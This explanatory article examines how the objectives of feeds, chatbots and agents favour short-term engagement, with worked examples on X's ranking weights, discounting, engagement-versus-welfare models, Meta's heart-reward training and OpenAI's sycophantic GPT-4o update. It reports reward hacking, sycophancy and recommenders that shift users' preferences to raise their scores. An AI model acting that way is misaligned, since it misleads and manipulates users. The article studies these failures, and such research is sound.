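# Designing AI objectives for long-term effects instead of engagement, speed or profit

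## What is an AI system's objective, and what makes one short-sighted?

An AI system's objective is the quantity that people train, tune or instruct it to maximize. For a social media feed, it may be the predicted number of replies and shares. For a chatbot, it may be the rating a person would give its answer, and for a software agent, the number of support tickets it closes in a day. Few people want these quantities for their own sake. They are proxies for things that are harder to measure, such as whether a reader was glad to have seen a post or whether a customer's problem went away.

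Companies can usually measure proxies of this kind within seconds or days, and many of these proxies track revenue. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms that earn their money from advertising benefit when people click, like and share more within the week or the quarter, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Researchers and some companies have proposed targets based on later outcomes, effects on people other than the user, or what users say they value. To compare these proposals, we first need terms for where in a system the target sits.

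### Where the target sits

A recommender system is software that picks and orders what each person sees on a platform. Moehring and colleagues describe four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules, selects a manageable set of candidates from what may be billions of items, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order slightly, for instance to avoid repetition. The objective is part of the scoring stage. Machine-learned models estimate how likely the user is to respond to a post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and places posts with higher totals nearer the top.

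Twitter released the weights its ranking algorithm gives to users' actions in 2023. It was the first major platform to do so, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In August 2026 the company, by then called X, published its current weights and far more of its ranking code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In Social Media Today's list of the weights, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" has a weight of −43, muting the author −59 and reporting the post −234.

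Take two posts and three of those terms. The probabilities below are hypothetical; the August weights are X's.

| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score, August weights | Score, December weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A museum's photograph | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.107 | 0.136 |
| A columnist's jibe at a politician | 4% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.148 | 0.105 |

In August the photograph scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.001 × 43 = 0.107. The jibe scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 5 − 0.004 × 43 = 0.148, so it ranks higher. Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the public code, that by early December X had raised the weight on a like to 0.708 and moved the weight on "not interested" to −55.72. If the reply weight stayed at 5, the photograph would rank higher, even though the posts and the reader are the same.

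*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's walkthrough of the same code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. So one report does not cancel 468 likes, even though 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score noticeably. If the chance of a report is one in 100,000, that term subtracts 0.00234, less than the 0.005 that a 1% chance of a like adds. Before reaching a final score, X also marks down repeated posts by the same author and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

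A chatbot's target is harder to identify because another model computes it. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the process. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write responses to prompts, scores them, and updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. When the scores are based on human judgement, this last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People cannot rate millions of responses, so the company asks them to compare a smaller number and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses they prefer. The reward model usually gives each response a score, r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when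 response 1 scores one point higher. The reward model's score then becomes the chatbot's target. OpenAI combines several such signals, and says that the weights it chooses for them shape how the finished model behaves.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a company's order system, and its target can be a written instruction. For example, its operator can tell it to "keep the average time to close a ticket under four minutes" without retraining the model. This works because the model has already been trained to follow instructions, so an agent has at least two targets, the written one and whatever shaped the model in training. A written target is also less precise than a ranking formula. The ticket instruction leaves unclear whether a customer who calls back the next day counts against the average, and how the model handles that case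 depends on its training.

### How a score weighs the future

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the time horizon can be an explicit number. Rewards arrive step by step, and training aims at the largest expected total, with later rewards shrunk. The standard formula, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comes to this:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the current action, r₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is 1, every reward counts in full however late it comes.

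Engineers discount future rewards for mathematical and modelling reasons that have little to do with impatience. Without discounting, the total reward over an endless task can be infinite. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so it ends with probability 1 − γ.

The multipliers 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a factor of 0.99, which makes the horizon about 100 steps. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) calculates a horizon of 20 weeks for a portfolio rebalanced weekly, using a weekly factor of 0.95. The horizon is a rule of thumb, and a reward 20 weeks away still counts for 36% of its face value at that factor. The horizon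 in real time also depends on the length of a step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds.

Suppose a system must choose between two options. Option A brings +10 now and −1 in each of the next 20 weeks. Option B brings +1 now and in each of the next 20 weeks. Without discounting, A totals −10 and B totals +21. With discounting, A is worth 10 − S and B is worth 1 + S, where S = γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰ is the present value of one point a week for the next 20 weeks.

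| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.82 | 5.6 weeks | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | −2.2 | 13.2 |

The two options score equally when S reaches 4.5, which happens near 0.82. Below that, A scores higher, even if the system forecasts all 20 bad weeks perfectly.

Many feeds and chatbots have no discount factor to adjust. X's formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, and a rater typically judges a chatbot's response right after reading it, before anyone has acted on the advice. Later effects have no weight unless somebody includes them in the objective. A company may do this indirectly, for example by observing which ranking weights keep users for months and choosing those.

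Lengthening the horizon does not always improve choices. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a toy example in which one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Very short-sighted and very far-sighted systems both choose the 10. Systems in the middle range choose the second branch because their score includes much of the gain but too little of the loss. Similarly, a company that starts measuring results over a week instead of a day could make worse choices if the benefit appears within the week and the harm in the month after.

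### Three faults that often pass for one

People call a target short-termist when it has any of several defects, and the remedies differ.

The score may cover too short a period, as in the example above, and a larger discount factor fixes this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed a similar problem, too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

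An objective may count too few people. Suppose option A's weekly losses fall on a neighbour whom the score leaves out. A then scores +10 at every discount factor, including 1, so lengthening the horizon never ranks it below doing nothing. Economists call such a cost an externality. According to Amnesty International (2025), hateful narratives spread on X in 2024 as mobs targeted mosques and refugee shelters in the United Kingdom. Engagement scores did not count the harm to those mosques and shelters.

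An objective may also measure the wrong thing. Chen, in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, recalls from engineering jobs at three platforms that optimising watch time at YouTube produced videos that were long for the sake of being long, and that optimising favourites and replies at Twitter put toxic posts at the top. Measuring watch time over twenty weeks would not fix this, because the system would still be optimising watch time. A feed can also learn what a user hates and serve more of it, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes, and it can do so over any horizon.

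Optimizing for retention, meaning whether a user comes back after some weeks, fixes the first fault but may leave the third in place. Moehring and colleagues class long-term retention among the clearer signals of what users want, but they also list compulsive use among the harms of recommender systems, and a compulsive user comes back every day. They prefer the goal of "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match a user's considered, forward-looking preferences. This goal addresses both time and measurement, but it still concerns only users, and they treat harms to society separately.

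The harder people optimise for a flawed measure, the more it misleads. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and it is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, when people write posts without thinking about ranking, a high reply count may well go with good conversation. Once replies earn reach, writers start trying to attract them and the ranker promotes whatever does, so the top of the feed fills with posts that get many replies but little good conversation. According to Mick, X introduced labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, and it describes those posts as getting no credit for predicted replies, although the public code does not confirm that the final switch is on. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues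 (2025) call this kind of repair patching, and it works only if someone can detect the bad behaviour. They use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores well but that the designer would not want if they understood it, and they expect the gap between reward and intention to matter more as training methods get stronger.

### The evaluation horizon and the optimisation horizon

A "long-term objective" can mean two things. The evaluation horizon is how long after an action its effects still count towards the system's score. The optimisation horizon is how many of its own future steps the system learns to plan across to raise that score.

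If a teacher grades each of a tutoring chatbot's hints by how much it should help the pupil in next month's exam, the evaluation horizon is a month. If training adjusts each hint using only that hint's own grade, the optimisation horizon is a single step, and training doesn't reinforce a hint for raising the grades of later hints. If training instead maximises the sum of grades over the whole course, it also reinforces hints for raising later grades, even if they do so by making the pupil reliant on further hints or the teacher a more generous grader.

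Farquhar and colleagues built their method on this difference. An ordinary reinforcement learning system picks the action with the highest sum of immediate and discounted future rewards. Their version drops the future rewards (a discount factor of 0) and adds an approval term. This term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects, so the foresight comes from the overseer rather than from the system's own search for reward.

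Conventional research also separates the horizon a system plans over from the one it is judged on, because planning over a shorter period can produce better long-term results. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers a system that plans with an imperfect model of its environment. Its designers judge it by one discount factor but have it plan with a smaller one, which shortens its horizon, because the model's errors accumulate over a long plan. Intermediate values work best, and the best value rises as the model becomes more accurate. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards on a grid within 5,000 steps and judged them mainly on the total collected. They similarly found that the most successful discount factor corresponded to a short horizon, about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were scattered.

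Safety is the other reason for the distinction. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that long-horizon optimisation gives a recommender a direct incentive to manipulate its users, for example by making their preferences easier to satisfy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) explains that a recommender can improve its score either by predicting its users more accurately or by changing them until they are easier to predict. A change in the training method may lead a recommender to start changing its users when it previously did not.

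A short optimisation horizon only partly protects against reward hacking over several steps. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this hacking could return in a system that still optimised one step at a time if the overseer based its approval on observed outcomes instead of a forecast. How an evaluator judges effects a month ahead therefore matters as much as whether it considers them.

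## Why does maximising engagement fail to give people what they value?

A company that ranks posts by predicted clicks and replies may want advertising money, but it may also believe that people click on what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. Such a platform can make its users worse off while appearing, from its data, to serve them better.

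### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely guess that the guest wanted more.

In the model, a user looks at items one after another. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Three numbers describe the content:

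- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The authors call this "moreishness".

When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, taking the impulsive self's habits into account. Each item also takes time the user could spend on something else. Let the value of that time be 1 per item.

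The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − 1 from each. After it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring the reflective self nothing and cost 1 each. So:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

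Suppose v is 2 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform picks content that is more moreish but otherwise the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the only thing that varies is a platform's moreishness (how strongly it tempts people to keep going), engagement peaks exactly where the user's utility reaches zero. A user's sessions can therefore double in length before the user suddenly leaves. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. The sudden exit depends on users accurately estimating what a visit is worth to them. Users who underestimate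 how hard they find it to stop would keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

Now suppose the platform instead improves its content, raising v from 2 to 2.1 and q from 0.8 to 0.9, and none of the content appeals to the impulsive self. Sessions again grow from 5 items to 10, but utility rises from 5 to 11. From session length alone, the platform cannot tell this case from the one in which utility fell to zero. A volunteer with no profit motive who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would face the same problem if the plug-in could only observe engagement.

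Moreish content is not always bad, because people may also enjoy what grabs them. If v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p, starting from the same point as before, utility climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 14 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until p reaches 0.5.

Engagement can also mislead when viewers don't act on impulse. Two instructional videos worth 3 each give viewers a utility of 4, after subtracting the value of their time. A series of five worth 1.5 each gives only 2.5 but keeps them watching for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, when the most engaging content differs from the best content, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

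Engagement and welfare therefore rise together when little of the content is moreish and the items are of roughly equal value, because longer sessions then mostly reflect longer genuine interest. By the paper's bound, if p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the ideal session is five items long, choosing content by engagement lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.6 out of about 5.

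A platform can't observe p or v directly, but it can look for signs of them. Surveys provide far too little data to rank all content, but they can show whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay, or insert a pause and count how many leave. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people visit, that is another warning sign.

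### Evidence from Twitter and X

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

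The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it largely reflects whom people chose to follow. The table shows the difference engagement ranking made, in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread between participants in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
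| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

In a 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues found that 62% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious with the engagement feed, but also happier. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform wants its users to come back in a good mood.

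Participants' stated preferences are weaker evidence against the engagement feed than the results on anger. They slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, and liked only its political tweets less, by a small margin. When asked whether they wanted to see the political tweets, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), their average answer was 0.47 for the engagement feed and 0.52 for the chronological one, so they were happy to see most of what either feed offered. Still, Twitter's ranking barely beat a list sorted by time, even though it drew on a far larger pool of tweets and a great deal of data about each person.

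Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from what people said they wanted. For each participant, they kept the ten tweets with the best answers out of the twenty or so the participant had rated. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement feed. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because the new feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side and tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed.

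People's considered preferences may therefore be partisan too. The researchers contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced the favouring of people's own racial or religious group. People may see that favouritism as a lapse but stand by their political loyalties. The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the partisan effect, since engagement ranking had picked about half of them and may have left few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

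These data are from 2023, and X has changed its ranking since. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, audited feeds from autumn 2024. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

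Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are why ranking by engagement fails to match people's values. People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, but their replies barely did, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like (ten times as much in the August 2026 weights), so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts could be shown more of them. This remains a hypothesis, because the team's labelled reactions came from only 149 people and included few replies.

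An audit of this kind compares posts, so it can't show how using one feed or the other affects people. To study those effects, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on their wellbeing, party loyalty or dislike of the other party. Their views on policy and current events moved to the right by 0.12 SD. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in any of these measures, including engagement.

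The wellbeing result fits the model, in which engagement can rise without making anyone better off. But it also counts against the claim that engagement ranking makes people miserable, at least within seven weeks. Only about 600 people switched to the algorithm, and they were unusual because they had earlier turned down X's default feed.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the lopsided political effect by whom people followed. The algorithm led people who started using it to follow conservative activists, and people who later left it kept following the accounts they had picked up. This makes it harder to treat a chronological feed as a record of what people chose for themselves, because an earlier ranking may have prompted even a deliberate act like following an account.

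### The case for trusting behaviour

There are good reasons to infer what people want from their behaviour, so the scholars who call continued reliance on these revealed preferences "indefensible", as *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) reports, go too far. A person who tells a researcher that they want more documentaries may never watch one. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists often trust behaviour more than stated preferences for this reason, and because people's answers may reflect what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Behavioural data is also plentiful, and it picks up tastes that people would struggle to put into words.

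Rankings based on behaviour can bring benefits too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. *Compass* (2026) notes that feeds based on behaviour keep users for longer than chronological ones. Building a feed entirely from stated preferences takes a lot of effort and loses the benefits of personalisation.

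The deepest objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the reflective self is the real one. Someone who calls celebrity gossip a waste of time but enjoys it every evening may only be repeating a respectable opinion. If so, a platform that removes the gossip because of a survey is being paternalistic and is wrong about what the person wants.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed participants about what they wanted from a feed and built feeds from their answers. Participants felt more strongly about these feeds, both for and against, than about feeds they had specified on a structured form, which suggests that a feed built from an interview can suit a person very well or very badly.

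But we can't settle the argument by measuring how long people spend on a feed, because the user in the model also spends longer on the feed that serves them worse. A better test is whether people's actions are consistent. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. The economists found "clear evidence that people have self-control problems", and concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

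Setting a limit on scrolling is an action that requires giving something up, so it reveals a preference just as much as scrolling does. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour alone then has conflicting evidence, and needs a further reason to favour the scrolling.

One possible standard is what people would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) calls these considered preferences. Some behaviour is good evidence of them. A person who compares several sofas and buys one has probably found a sofa they want. Watching a video to the end is weaker evidence, because the viewer may have liked it, been curious, or hated it and kept watching anyway. Similarly, in the 2024 data from X, likes were a much better guide to people's values than replies.

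A system trained to predict behaviour may also end up favouring quick emotional reactions over more reliable, considered judgements, even if nobody intends it to. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that these reactions are easier to predict because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person.

The defence therefore shows that platforms should keep using behavioural data, which few critics dispute, but not that more engagement means more value. Milli and colleagues argue for giving stated preferences more weight alongside engagement, as does *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults.

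### Can a user retrain the algorithm?

Users who know that a feed learns from their behaviour can act differently to change what it learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides for how long. Users settle on a habit of accepting or refusing each kind of item. The algorithm learns these habits, estimates each user's type from their responses, and recommends whatever is expected to bring the most engagement.

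In one of Shirali's examples, a person opens a music app at work and wants calm music. This person is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. The algorithm recommends the singer because people listen to those songs for longer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to this user each time and the singer is worth 8.

How hard it is for the user to steer the algorithm depends on the app's other listeners. If enough of them share the user's aim, the user can get calm music from the start just by being known to reject the singer often enough. If their behaviour strongly favours the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer by default, and the user has to refuse outright to distinguish themselves from other listeners.

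Refusing earns nothing now and 10 every time afterwards. Accepting earns 8 every time. With a discount factor of γ, refusing is better when 10γ is greater than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must then be longer than five interactions. In general, the user needs a horizon longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from the item the user really wants and r(a) the reward from the tempting one.

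A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm has no incentive to offer anything else. In effect, the algorithm has trained the user. The required horizon is longest when the two rewards are close. If the singer is worth 9.5, the user has to look more than 20 interactions ahead. The user then loses only 0.5 with each bad recommendation, which is easy to ignore, but loses 50 over 100 interactions, whereas a single refusal would have given up only 9.5.

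A "not for me" button can make this signalling easier. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's utility by 0.5, and the singer holds listeners twice as long as calm music does. The user can then signal with the button and still listen to the singer some of the time, so they give up less by signalling. With the singer worth 8, the required horizon drops from 5 interactions to 3.25. The lost utility is part of what makes the signal believable, because people who really want the singer have no reason to accept it.

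X's "not interested" button is an example, but such buttons often disappoint in practice. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to match their recommendations to their stated preferences, even with controls. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has exact information about what each habit means, so one refusal can be enough. A real system has to learn from noisy data, and a user may have to refuse many times before anything changes.

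The same model covers chatbots. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that can keep a client talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays progress. The client can refuse to engage when the chatbot does this, but over weeks of therapy the algorithm chooses whether to start each session that way.

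## What do chatbots learn when they are rewarded for immediate approval?

Chatbot users can rate a response with a single tap, so approval is as easy to collect as clicks on a feed. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn heart emojis from users. It was reasonable to try this because annotators in ordinary RLHF judge responses by guidelines that researchers wrote, and the public may want something else.

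### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers selected a million responses so that 10% had hearts. They trained a reward model on this set to estimate how likely a response was to get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

Next they trained the chatbot itself on the highest-scoring of the four responses it wrote to each prompt. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Training was otherwise identical.

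Picking the best of four responses can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's responses gush, and that the reward model always scores gushing responses higher. The chance that at least one in four gushes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the chatbot learned to copy the winners exactly, 59% of its responses would gush after one round and 97% after two. Real training moves more slowly. Meta penalised the chatbot for drifting far from its starting point, and the other two reward models rewarded other qualities.

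Meta then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. The table combines those results with the company's internal tests of helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
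| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the moderate version's gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Helpfulness fell by 16% in the aggressive version. Safety got slightly worse in both versions, probably in part because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the heart data, but it made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

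The chatbot's most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, although its responses stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The aggressive version overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. A user may leave a heart because of help they got several messages earlier, but the reward model learns to associate the heart with the farewell.

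Approval and engagement can conflict. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A company that wanted users to send as many messages as possible would not want its chatbot to end conversations early.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day responses that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, that means a 52% chance instead. Ten points is also a very large increase, since the average message has a 0.1% chance of receiving a heart.

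The researchers controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but the link is still a correlation. People who enjoy a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, in which case training it to collect more hearts would not make anyone come back. The published results of the live tests include hearts but not return visits.

The study did not measure sycophancy either, so it is unknown whether training the chatbot to earn hearts made it agree with more false claims. The training would not have stopped it from agreeing with them, because the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

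### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

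Besides adding the ratings, the update brought in newer data and made more use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a signal can weaken the existing ones even if nobody changes them. In Meta's aggressive version, for example, adding hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%.

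A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. Thumbs-up data is more contentious. According to the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, considers it risky to include at all because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can fail.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

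Return visits seem to have counted in the update's favour. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the trial preferred the updated version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures. OpenAI's own accounts say it tests "usage patterns" but do not mention return visits.

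As a remedy, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the rate at which users came back the next day, a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, was also higher for the flattering version. A longer trial might have shown people tiring of the flattery. Users began complaining as soon as the update went public, although those who complained were the most vocal and may not be typical.

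A company can also select for retention without training on it, by releasing an update only when a trial shows that retention rises. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which keeps a change if it raises the score and otherwise does nothing. The pressure is much weaker, though, because a trial chooses between a handful of versions, whereas Meta's training ran for about 10,000 steps. A trial can favour flattery only if one of the versions already flatters, as one did in April 2025.

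After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over the model's behaviour even when user trials went well. But the version it restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying".

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people come back to a product because it is useful.

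When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), about 100,000 people still used it every day, or 0.1% of daily users. So some people want an agreeable chatbot enough to campaign for one, but they are a small minority.

### Does approval training cause sycophancy?

Neither case shows whether rewarding immediate approval makes chatbots sycophantic. Meta ran a well-controlled comparison but did not measure sycophancy, while OpenAI saw sycophancy after making several changes at once.

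There is a good theoretical reason to expect chatbots rewarded for immediate approval to learn to agree with users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that judging responses within a single session favours whatever feels supportive at the time. A response can comfort someone after an argument without agreeing that the other person was to blame. But when a response does both, a single rating covers both, so the chatbot can learn to agree as well as to comfort.

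Later outcomes do little to correct what chatbots learn from immediate approval. If someone regrets leaving a job six months after discussing it with a chatbot, it is hard to know which response contributed, or whether any did. A thumbs-up arrives immediately and is tied to a particular response. Anderson and colleagues expect training to follow approval because it is plentiful and easy to assign, and they warn that tests of single sessions will miss harm that builds up gradually.

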